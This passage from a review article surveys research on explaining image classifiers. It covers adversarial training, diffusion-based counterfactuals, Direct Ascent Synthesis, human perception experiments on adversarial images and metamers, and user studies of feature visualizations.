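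They also distinguish the signal, the part of an image that predicts the label, from the rest of the image. In photographs of cats and dogs with varied backgrounds, the animal is the signal. They prove that an ideal classifier, one with perfect knowledge of how the data arise, has gradients that contain only signal. They further hypothesize that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients contain only signal.

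The hypothesis is open to doubt because the wrong-label experiments found faint patterns in ordinary photographs that predict the label but that people cannot see. If a classifier used these patterns, its gradients could consist entirely of signal and still be unreadable to people.

Training with a per-pixel budget also pushes most of the gradient's entries close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain this sparsity with what is in effect the linear argument. The damage an attack can do grows with the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, so training against the attack penalises this sum. For example, a gradient with a single nonzero entry of 1 and a gradient with 100 entries of 0.1 both have squared entries that add up to 1, but their absolute entries add up to 1 and 10. The penalty therefore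 favours the first gradient, which concentrates on one pixel.

Lunk and colleagues' proof covers two-layer networks with two classes, trained with a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the perturbation budget shrinks, training selects from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, favoring those with both a small sum of absolute gradient entries and low complexity.

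They also tested larger networks, ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gradients were sparser when the per-pixel budget was larger, and even a small budget increased sparsity while accuracy stayed close to normal. Training with a whole-image budget did not increase sparsity. Santurkar and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues both used whole-image budgets, so sparsity cannot explain why their images were readable.

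### Whether a robust model can explain an ordinary one

Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a human prior on the features that a network can learn. Their image search needs no regulariser because the training already favours readable features. The resulting pictures may be faithful to the robust network, but people often want an explanation of an ordinary network.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the two kinds of network must differ. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features (say, 10,000) each average 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, with random variation of about 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the variation to 0.01, so the sign of the average is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

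An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can move this average from 0.04 to −0.04, which makes it wrong more than 99.9% of the time but hardly changes the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on such data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A simple linear classifier depends on the weak features after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The adversarially trained classifier's prototype would show the strong feature, which has almost no influence on the ordinary classifier's answers.

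One way around the problem is to deploy the robust network itself, so that the pictures come from the network in use. This lowers accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues measured by how much on CIFAR-10, where their ordinary network was 92.2% accurate. The attacks in the last two columns use the same ε as the training.

| ε in training | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
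|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 91.8% | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| 0.31 | 88.4% | 68.7% | 8.8% |
| 1.25 | 75.8% | 39.8% | 3.3% |

The middle row has the training budget that they used for their readable CIFAR-10 images, so the training that made the images readable lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The drop can be much larger on harder tasks. Santurkar and colleagues' network for all 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 45% accurate.

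Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget may be enough. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images from a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a budget low enough to keep its accuracy high. This would suit a developer who has yet to choose a network, but it does not help explain an ordinary network already in use.

### Keeping the search among realistic images

Methods for explaining an ordinary network usually leave it unchanged and restrict the images instead. According to *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), the change in a visual counterfactual should be semantically meaningful as well as small. To make the change meaningful, recent methods use a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise in many small steps.

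*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) combines a diffusion model with projected gradient descent. For example, the original photograph might show a horse and the target class might be "zebra".

1. Mix the current image x with random noise n, as x′ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · n. The number ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise from x′, one step at a time. At first this gives a realistic horse that differs slightly from the original.
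3. Run the classifier on the cleaned image. Calculate the gradient of its loss for "zebra" plus a penalty on the distance from the original photograph.
4. Use this gradient to change x by one step of projected gradient descent, and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, the output of this stage is the last cleaned image, which might now have stripes.

The noise makes it hard for the search to succeed with static. If ᾱ is 0.8, step 1 multiplies the image by 0.89 and the noise by 0.45. A perturbation of 0.02 shrinks to 0.018, and the noise is typically 25 times as strong. The diffusion model will probably remove both. Broad dark bands on the horse's body are more likely to survive, so they can lower the loss and accumulate from round to round.

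But the diffusion model was trained on many pictures, perhaps including zebras. The classifier's gradient may add only faint bands, which the diffusion model completes with crisp stripes and a stiff mane. The final image is still a valid counterfactual if the classifier labels it "zebra", which anyone can check by running the classifier. But this check doesn't show which changes mattered. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relies on manes even if the stripes alone changed the label. Restoring the original mane and running the classifier again would test whether the mane mattered.

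Some methods also use a robust network. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes a method designed for any ImageNet classifier. It keeps changes small by starting the diffusion process late and penalising distance from the original image. It also uses a robust network's gradient to constrain the direction of the search, which could otherwise produce changes with no visible meaning. Stripes in the resulting image could therefore come from the classifier, the diffusion model or the robust network.

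*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a robust network. Its method uses other explanation algorithms to find the image region that matters most to the classifier, prunes the adversarial gradient, and combines the resulting attack with a diffusion model that makes the change realistic. This leaves fewer possible sources for the stripes, but the diffusion model is still one of them, and an error in locating the important region would carry over into the counterfactual.

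One can measure the classifier's contribution directly by replacing the classifier and keeping everything else the same. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares pictures made with the same random seed and class label, once with an ordinary classifier guiding the diffusion and once with a robust one. The robust classifier gave better pictures, so the diffusion model was not solely responsible for their quality. However, the comparison was about picture quality and does not show which details came from the classifier. For the horse, it would be more informative to substitute a classifier known to ignore stripes. If stripes still appeared, the diffusion model must have supplied them.

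Published evaluations seldom settle such questions. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) complain that evaluations vary widely and often consist of inspecting individual examples and running small user studies. A convincing image of a zebra passes visual inspection whether the stripes came from the classifier or the diffusion model.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

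*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes a way to get natural-looking images from ordinary versions of CLIP, a model that was not trained to produce images. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a matching description have similar lists. Changing pixels directly to match the embedding of a description gives the usual noise-like patterns. Fort and Whitaker got natural-looking images by using a prior that was not trained on photographs, so the prior could not supply a recognizable object such as a zebra.

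Direct Ascent Synthesis builds the image from layers of different resolution, from a single pixel (1 by 1) up to the full 224 by 224:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄ )

Each layer P_r is an r-by-r-pixel picture, enlarged to full size before the addition, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers together for 100 steps. At each step it averages the gradient over 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image and over three CLIP models, although one model is enough.

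The layers change which patterns grow fastest. In the made-up classifier's image of 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel of a 2-by-2 layer covers 2,500 image pixels, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If the static's pluses and minuses balance within each quarter of the image, they cancel out, and the half-and-half pattern contributes 2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5. In the full-resolution layer, the gradient for each pixel is only about 0.01 and consists mostly of static. After one step, the half-and-half pattern is therefore about 250 times as strong as the static. A direct search over pixels would instead make the static ten times as strong as the pattern.

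Like Olah and colleagues' wave patterns, the new coordinates can still produce any image, including static, because they include a full-resolution layer, but they make static slow to appear. Fort and Whitaker tested the parts of their method on one example. Changing the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern, and adding the shifts, noise and several models gave some structure. The image became coherent only when they also used the layers.

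The layers contain no information about volcanoes, so when the method produces a recognisable volcano, its shape must come from CLIP. This answers the objection about priors better than a diffusion model could. Fort and Whitaker also found that, with the same layers, some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images, for no obvious reason, which is further evidence that the images depend on the model.

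The prior still determines which of CLIP's patterns a viewer sees. Fort and Whitaker accept that many images match the same embedding, and that readable and noise-like images both genuinely predict it. Their method is designed to find the readable ones, so a viewer who saw only the volcano would not learn that a noise-like image could score just as well.

Some choices that improve the pictures also remove information about CLIP. Without intervention, the search tended to write the requested subject into the image as text. Fort and Whitaker prevented this by penalising similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", and they added terms such as "volumetric lighting" to make the images more attractive. Although the text is a nuisance in image generation, it is useful for explanation because it suggests that written words can raise CLIP's score for a subject even when the picture does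 not show it.

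## Perception experiments on what people see in adversarial images

In most of the image experiments, the researchers judged whether a picture was readable. Perception experiments ask participants instead, nearly always by having them pick from a fixed set of answers (forced choice). The wrong answers offered can affect the score as much as the image does.

### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some strange images as familiar objects and asked them to guess the labels. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. One was an orange-yellow blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Each image appeared above two labels, AlexNet's and a random one from another image. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with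 the 50% expected from guessing.

A random alternative can make the choice easy. Someone who sees only an orange-yellow blob will prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" because of the colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore repeated the experiment with AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, which was "pretzel" for the blob. They ran eight experiments, with 200 people in most of them and 400 in the last.

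| Images | Choice | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned images | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| The same 48 | Network's label among 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| The same 48 | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| 8 images of static | The image that matches a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
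| 100 perturbed digits | Nine digits, without the original | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| 22 photographs with one perturbed corner | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 106 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the last column and concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found modest agreement between humans and machines. Most of the averages in the second-to-last column come from their paper.

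The two columns differ so much because a person needs very few matches to count as above chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match AlexNet once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people guessing at random would pass this test. Of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels, none matched AlexNet on as many as half of the images.

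Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. One picture looked like a chain-link fence, and most people who saw it agreed with AlexNet. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. AlexNet's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63% of the images, but its average rank was ninth, so it must have ranked much lower for many of the others.

### How the answer options change the score

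Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple visual properties to eliminate labels. One fooling image, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a fluorescent orange curve, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, which can also have a glowing curve. When 100 people chose among competing labels like these for ten images, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Another 100 people saw the same images with random alternatives and agreed 49.8% of the time.

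A simple model shows how strongly the options can affect the score. Suppose the orange curve tells a person that 5% of all labels could fit, including the network's, but nothing about which of these is right. The person guesses among the listed labels that fit. If there are n options and the wrong ones are random, the expected score is

(1 − 0.95ⁿ) / (0.05n)

| Options | Expected score | Chance |
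|---|---|---|
| 2, random alternative | 97.5% | 50% |
| 4, random alternatives | 93% | 25% |
| 48, random alternatives | 38% | 2.1% |
| All 1,000 labels | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4, alternatives that all fit | 25% | 25% |

The person knows the same thing about the image in every row. The network gave "volcano" a probability above 99% with all 1,000 labels available. People mostly did not see what distinguished a volcano from a table lamp for the network, or did not connect it with volcanoes.

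How often people agree with the network also depends on which images they see. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group of people which of the five looked most and least like the class. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, even though the alternative labels were random and the network was equally confident about both sets. If a researcher shows only the most readable image of a penguin, viewers will overestimate how closely the network's representation of a penguin resembles their own.

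Results for static depend on how researchers make it. Zhou and Firestone's static came from Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search, and many of the images contain a small object, often near the centre, that people can see if they look closely. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident. They showed 200 people three of these images at a time, with photographs of the target class, and asked which image contained the object. Agreement was at the chance level of one in three, and no single image did significantly better. This procedure is close to activation maximisation without a regulariser, so the result is direct evidence that people can't read such prototypes, even when they know the class.

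Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will tend to see the target class in an adversarial image if the noise is visible, the attack works across models, and the attacked system recognises ordinary images as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested a similar idea with 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. With competing labels, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

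However, the experiment's design lowered this last figure. Dujmović and colleagues had removed any image that plainly showed its class, and they based the competing labels on what 20 other people had said the images looked like. The low score therefore shows that the network's label was not the first to come to mind, but people may still have seen some resemblance, which is all the conjecture requires.

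The two teams also disagree about why people cannot read the faintest perturbations. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the limits of human eyesight and computer screens may be responsible, since some perturbations are too small for a screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that one algorithm produced both readable and unreadable images. They add that some attacks change only an object's colour or pose, which people can see but ignore when they name the object.

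### Small perturbations of photographs

Most attacks leave the original object clearly visible. Someone who sees a slightly perturbed image of a cat will call it a cat, so an experimenter needs a more sensitive measure to find out whether the perturbation affected the person's perception at all.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 participants each photograph for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack targeted ten networks at once, each with an extra layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. It changed every pixel value by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is enough to notice but not enough to hide the animal from someone with unlimited time. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues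 turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise the same but largely removed its effect on networks.

The perturbations influenced people's choices slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants. People made between 4 and 9 percentage points more errors with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. The upright perturbation may have obscured important parts of the animal, so the extra errors do not prove that people saw something of the other class. This obscuring may explain some of the effect, because in a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the inverted one.

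Veerabadran and colleagues avoided the problem by showing people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. Three experiments, with 389 to 396 people each, used perturbations of 2 to 16 on the 255-point scale. Chance performance was 50%.

- In the first of the three, both copies showed, say, a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident. People chose the more cat-like copy, though they might have been choosing the sharper one.
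- In another, one copy of a different object had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. This controls for the amount of noise but not for how visible it is against the photograph.
- In the last, one copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which copy was more like a cat in some rounds and which was more like a truck in others.

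The cat-and-truck design gives the most convincing evidence, because blur or distortion alone could not make people choose one copy of an image as the better cat and the other as the better truck. However, the questions were odd, since a participant might have to decide which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

In all three experiments, people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points on average. The effect increased with the size of the perturbation. With the smallest perturbations in the last experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

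These results suggest that non-robust features may not be entirely invisible to people. Human vision seems to respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks do, though far more weakly. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that both are sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. But this sensitivity is almost no help in interpreting a perturbation, because a person who relied on it to tell which of two classes an attacker had aimed for would be right only 52 times out of 100.

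People's choices also depended on the kind of network attacked. In one experiment, 396 people compared images perturbed to fool a vision transformer with images perturbed to fool a convolutional network, an older design that applies the same small filters across the whole image. They more often chose the transformer's image as the better example of the target class. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph, but edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16), so it probably doesn't fully explain the preference.

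### Perturbations made with robust models

The effects are much larger when the perturbations come from robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed online participants images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal, so chance was about 11%. The perturbations came from an ordinary ResNet-50 or from versions with different amounts of adversarial training. The largest perturbation budget was 30 for the whole image, or about 0.08 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

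With untargeted attacks on a robust network at this budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. With targeted attacks, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time, after a correction for inattentive answers. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending the photograph with a picture of the target animal within the same budget had almost none either. The robust network's perturbations therefore changed people's answers much more efficiently.

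Gaziv and colleagues found that the targeted attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on random noise (70%). Untargeted attacks disrupted people's answers about equally at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Disrupting people's answers as much as those of robust networks took a perturbation about twice as large.

If an attack alters an image to make a network answer "dog", and people also see a dog in it, it is doubtful whether the network has made a mistake. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used a standard robustness test, attacking the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Their best robust network misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images. Three members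 of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to sort these 2,629 images into the ten classes, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the original photographs, which they classified afterwards. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. They describe 39% of the 727 invalid images as deceptive, because the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Most of the other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

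The limit on pixel changes apparently did not keep the original object recognisable in about 7% of the test set. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and their estimate of human accuracy rose from 90.5% to 96.5%. Both human figures assume that people would correctly classify every image the network got right. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, three raters from one research team are also too few for a precise estimate. CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that slight changes can easily hide an object.

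A deceptive image succeeds as an explanation because people can understand it as a counterfactual. They see a different object in it, and the network also classifies it differently. But the image comes from a robust network. The ordinary network in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment produced nothing comparable, even when much larger changes to the image were allowed.

### Model metamers

A model metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example. It produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound, but may look or sound completely different to people. The term comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

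Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by starting from noise and using gradient descent to find

x′ = the input with the lowest ‖f_k(x′) − f_k(x)‖ / ‖f_k(x)‖

where x is the natural image and f_k(x) is the list of activations at stage k of the network. Each stage of these networks receives only the output of earlier stages. If the activations match at stage k, they therefore match at every later stage too, and the network gives both inputs the same label. Ilyas and colleagues had built their non-robust dataset in a similar way.

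About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a metamer or a natural image, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 object categories, so chance was 6.25%. People recognised metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks classified the same metamers about as accurately as natural images. Feather and colleagues found this in all ten standard image networks they tested and in two speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise to people trying to identify a word from 793 options.

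People's wrong answers to late-stage metamers had no consistent pattern, so there is no sign that people saw even a particular colour or texture in them. The metamers were still hard to recognise when networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made them much easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Even so, late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were harder to recognise than natural images. Some of the correct answers were also probably lucky or partly informed guesses, since people chose from only 16 options.

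A smoothness penalty like those used for prototypes also helped, though less than adversarial training did. As with Fort and Whitaker's volcano, someone who saw only the readable version would not learn that static can produce the same activations.

Other networks tended to have trouble with the same metamers as people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore, in addition to those it must ignore to do its task. *MAME*, a method from 2026, uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers.

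### Guessing a label and understanding a decision

Someone who picks "volcano" for the image of the orange curve has predicted the network's answer but may not know the reason for it. The network could be responding to the colour, the curve, a fine texture inside the curve, or all three. Only someone who knew which of these mattered could predict the label if the curve were blue. Researchers could test for this knowledge by editing the image, asking people to predict the new label, and then running the network. The experiments above asked people only to match images with labels.

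Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images and would have struggled without a list of labels. They reply that networks also choose from a list, and that labels and context help people to recognise ordinary objects in poor pictures too. This is a fair defence of comparing people with machines, but the list is a problem for explanation, because a developer looking for an unknown fault has no short list containing the right answer.

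In the experiment with eight images of static, people's accuracy rose from trial to trial, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that training could help people anticipate a network's labels. A simpler possible explanation is that all eight images stayed on the screen, so people who had confidently matched a few of them could rule those out on later trials.

Buckner takes Zhou and Firestone's results to suggest that networks classify images by what they look like but cannot distinguish looking like an object from being one. A person can see that a blob looks like a bagel and still know it is a blob, while a classifier with a fixed list of objects has no label for the difference. On this reading, people can predict the network's labels because they match images to objects by resemblance in roughly the same way as the network.

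Metamers give reason to doubt that people and networks use the same features when they agree on a label. Both give the same labels to most ordinary photographs, yet the networks keep those labels when the photographs are changed into metamers that look like noise to people. When both label one of Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs a dog, people may recognise it by its snout and ears, while the network may depend mostly on the texture of its fur.

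## User studies of whether prototypes help people predict a model

Forward simulation tests whether an explanation helps people predict how a network will respond to new images, unlike matching a strange image with a label, which tests what people see in that image. In most forward simulation studies of prototypes, people predict the response of one unit inside the network rather than its final output.

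The useful measure is how much an explanation adds to what people can predict without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines this as

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

where P is the probability that a person's prediction is right. An accuracy of 67% is a large gain if people without the explanation score 50%, and a small one if they score 60%.

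### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units in the middle layers of GoogLeNet. Each unit was one filter, with its activation averaged over all positions in the image.

1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine images that excite the unit strongly. On the other side are nine that excite it very weakly.
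2. In the centre are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant clicks on the photograph that they think excites the unit more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the correct answer.

In one trial, the strongly exciting images were synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, and contained eyes and earthy colours. The correct photograph showed a frog. The weakly exciting images also contained eyes, along with shapes like limbs, so the frog resembled both sets. Each of the ten participants saw a different pair of photographs for this unit, and eight answered correctly. They only had to judge which set a photograph resembled more, not work out what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when people got the answer right.

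The ten participants in the first experiment, who all knew this type of network, were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and close to the chance level of 50% without any images to study. Real photographs that excited the unit strongly or weakly, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, raised accuracy to 92%. Participants were also more confident with the photographs than with the synthetic images, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

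A second experiment, with 23 people, found a wider gap between photographs and synthetic images. With nine images of each kind, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. With a single strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. The single-image test is closer to how publications often present prototypes, and its accuracy for synthetic images was well below the 82% in the first experiment. Experts did no better than lay people in the second experiment. In the first, units that researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than random ones.

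Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For one unit, four of ten people answered correctly with synthetic images and nine of ten with photographs. For another, it was the other way round, so the synthetic images sometimes conveyed something the photographs did not.

One reason for the gap may be that the synthetic images excited the units about ten times as strongly as the most exciting photographs did. It did not help to stop the search once an image excited a unit as strongly as a photograph does, because the images then had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features.

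Comparing the two kinds of image on photographs may favor photographs, since they naturally resemble each other. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural inputs. But the test also lets participants choose correctly for the wrong reason. If the photographs that excite a unit all show dogs on lawns, a participant can pick the new photograph with a lawn and be right, even if the unit responds only to dogs.

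### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic images claim that these images separate what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. A participant who thought the unit responds to lawns, when it actually responds to dogs, would choose wrongly.

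Five groups of 50 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

| Images to study | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthetic images thus added about 7 percentage points, as did everything else tested. Even this gain may overstate how much people learned about the units, because two rules that use no information about the unit would each give an accuracy of 63%. One is to always choose the copy that hides less of the main object, and the other is to always choose the copy whose square covers the less varied area.

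The participants seem to have tried, as they took between 4 and 9 seconds per trial, and two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1% to 6% higher. Part of the difficulty came from the photographs, since accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation. A square of fixed size may also cover several features at once, which limits how much a precise understanding of the unit can help.

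Fel and colleagues used the same kind of test in their user study, where they found a benefit from MACO's images but not from the Fourier images. The study had 191 participants and tested class logits, so the images were prototypes of whole classes. With fewer than 50 people per group on average, it could easily have missed a 7-point gain from the Fourier images. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people also found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than two convolutional networks.

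### Whether quick predictions are a fair test

Olah and colleagues developed synthetic images for researchers who study a unit in detail, so trials that last a few seconds may underestimate how useful the images are. A researcher can generate many varied images for one unit, form a hypothesis about what it responds to, and test that hypothesis on real photographs, as Olah and colleagues did for the unit that responded to fur.

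This objection applies most strongly to the choice between two photographs, where a rough resemblance is enough. It applies less to the covering test, because someone who has learned from synthetic images that a unit responds to fur should be able to tell that covering the fur matters more than covering the lawn. The images are supposed to provide exactly this kind of causal knowledge. Combining synthetic images with photographs, as researchers often do in practice, did not help either.

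Neither experiment gave people hours to study one unit or let them see its connections to other units. The results therefore apply best when readers see prototypes as a few finished pictures, which is how they usually see them. A longer study could still show a benefit for specialists, but it would need a comparison group that spent the same time studying photographs.

### Newer and larger networks

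The early studies used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether progress in computer vision had made units easier to understand. One reason it might have is that larger networks have more units and so might use less superposition. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt with 89 million, including some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. At least 63 people per network did the same task of choosing between two photographs, for 84 random units.

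With photographs as explanations, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, they were less accurate on every network tested, and tended to do worse on networks that were better classifiers. The study didn't test synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

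Synthetic images of a ResNet-50 made robust by adversarial training helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. The readable images that robust networks produce therefore help people predict the robust networks themselves. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the robust ResNet-50.

Testing people on slightly less extreme photographs affected their accuracy more than any difference between networks did. The original test used photographs from the very ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained version of it, using photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the explanations were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

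The harder test would be unfair if the photographs that activate a unit most formed a separate group with its own subject. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this and found that the activations tapered off smoothly. So people had learned to recognise the few photographs that activate a unit most, but could not recognise others that activate it less, but still strongly. Most photographs a network processes in use activate the unit even less.

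### Success by elimination

Participants can also answer correctly by knowing what a unit does not respond to. If all the weakly exciting images show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly exciting images with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's range, which contain little or no information about what excites it. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

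The difference between these baselines is enough to reverse a ranking. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 gained 23 points over its new baseline and the transformer gained about 27. People can score high by elimination without knowing what the unit detects. Elimination is still a legitimate way to predict, and it would help a developer too if the two candidates were this different.

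Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. They used sparse autoencoders to find feature directions in six vision transformers. For each feature, people studied a MACO image, nine photographs that activate the feature, and maps showing where in each photograph it activates. Some then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to activate. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

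The score for a click corrects for how widely a feature spreads across an image. Let p be the share of the image where the activation is lower than at the clicked point, and p_μ the share where it is below average. Then

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, which counts as chance. If a feature activates in a small area, so that 80% of the image has below-average activation, a click on a point with higher activation than 90% of the image scores 0.75.

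The table gives the median location scores, multiplied by 100. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by another model. The first two networks learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use without a fixed list of classes.

| Network | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
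| ViT-S, labelled data | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled data | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

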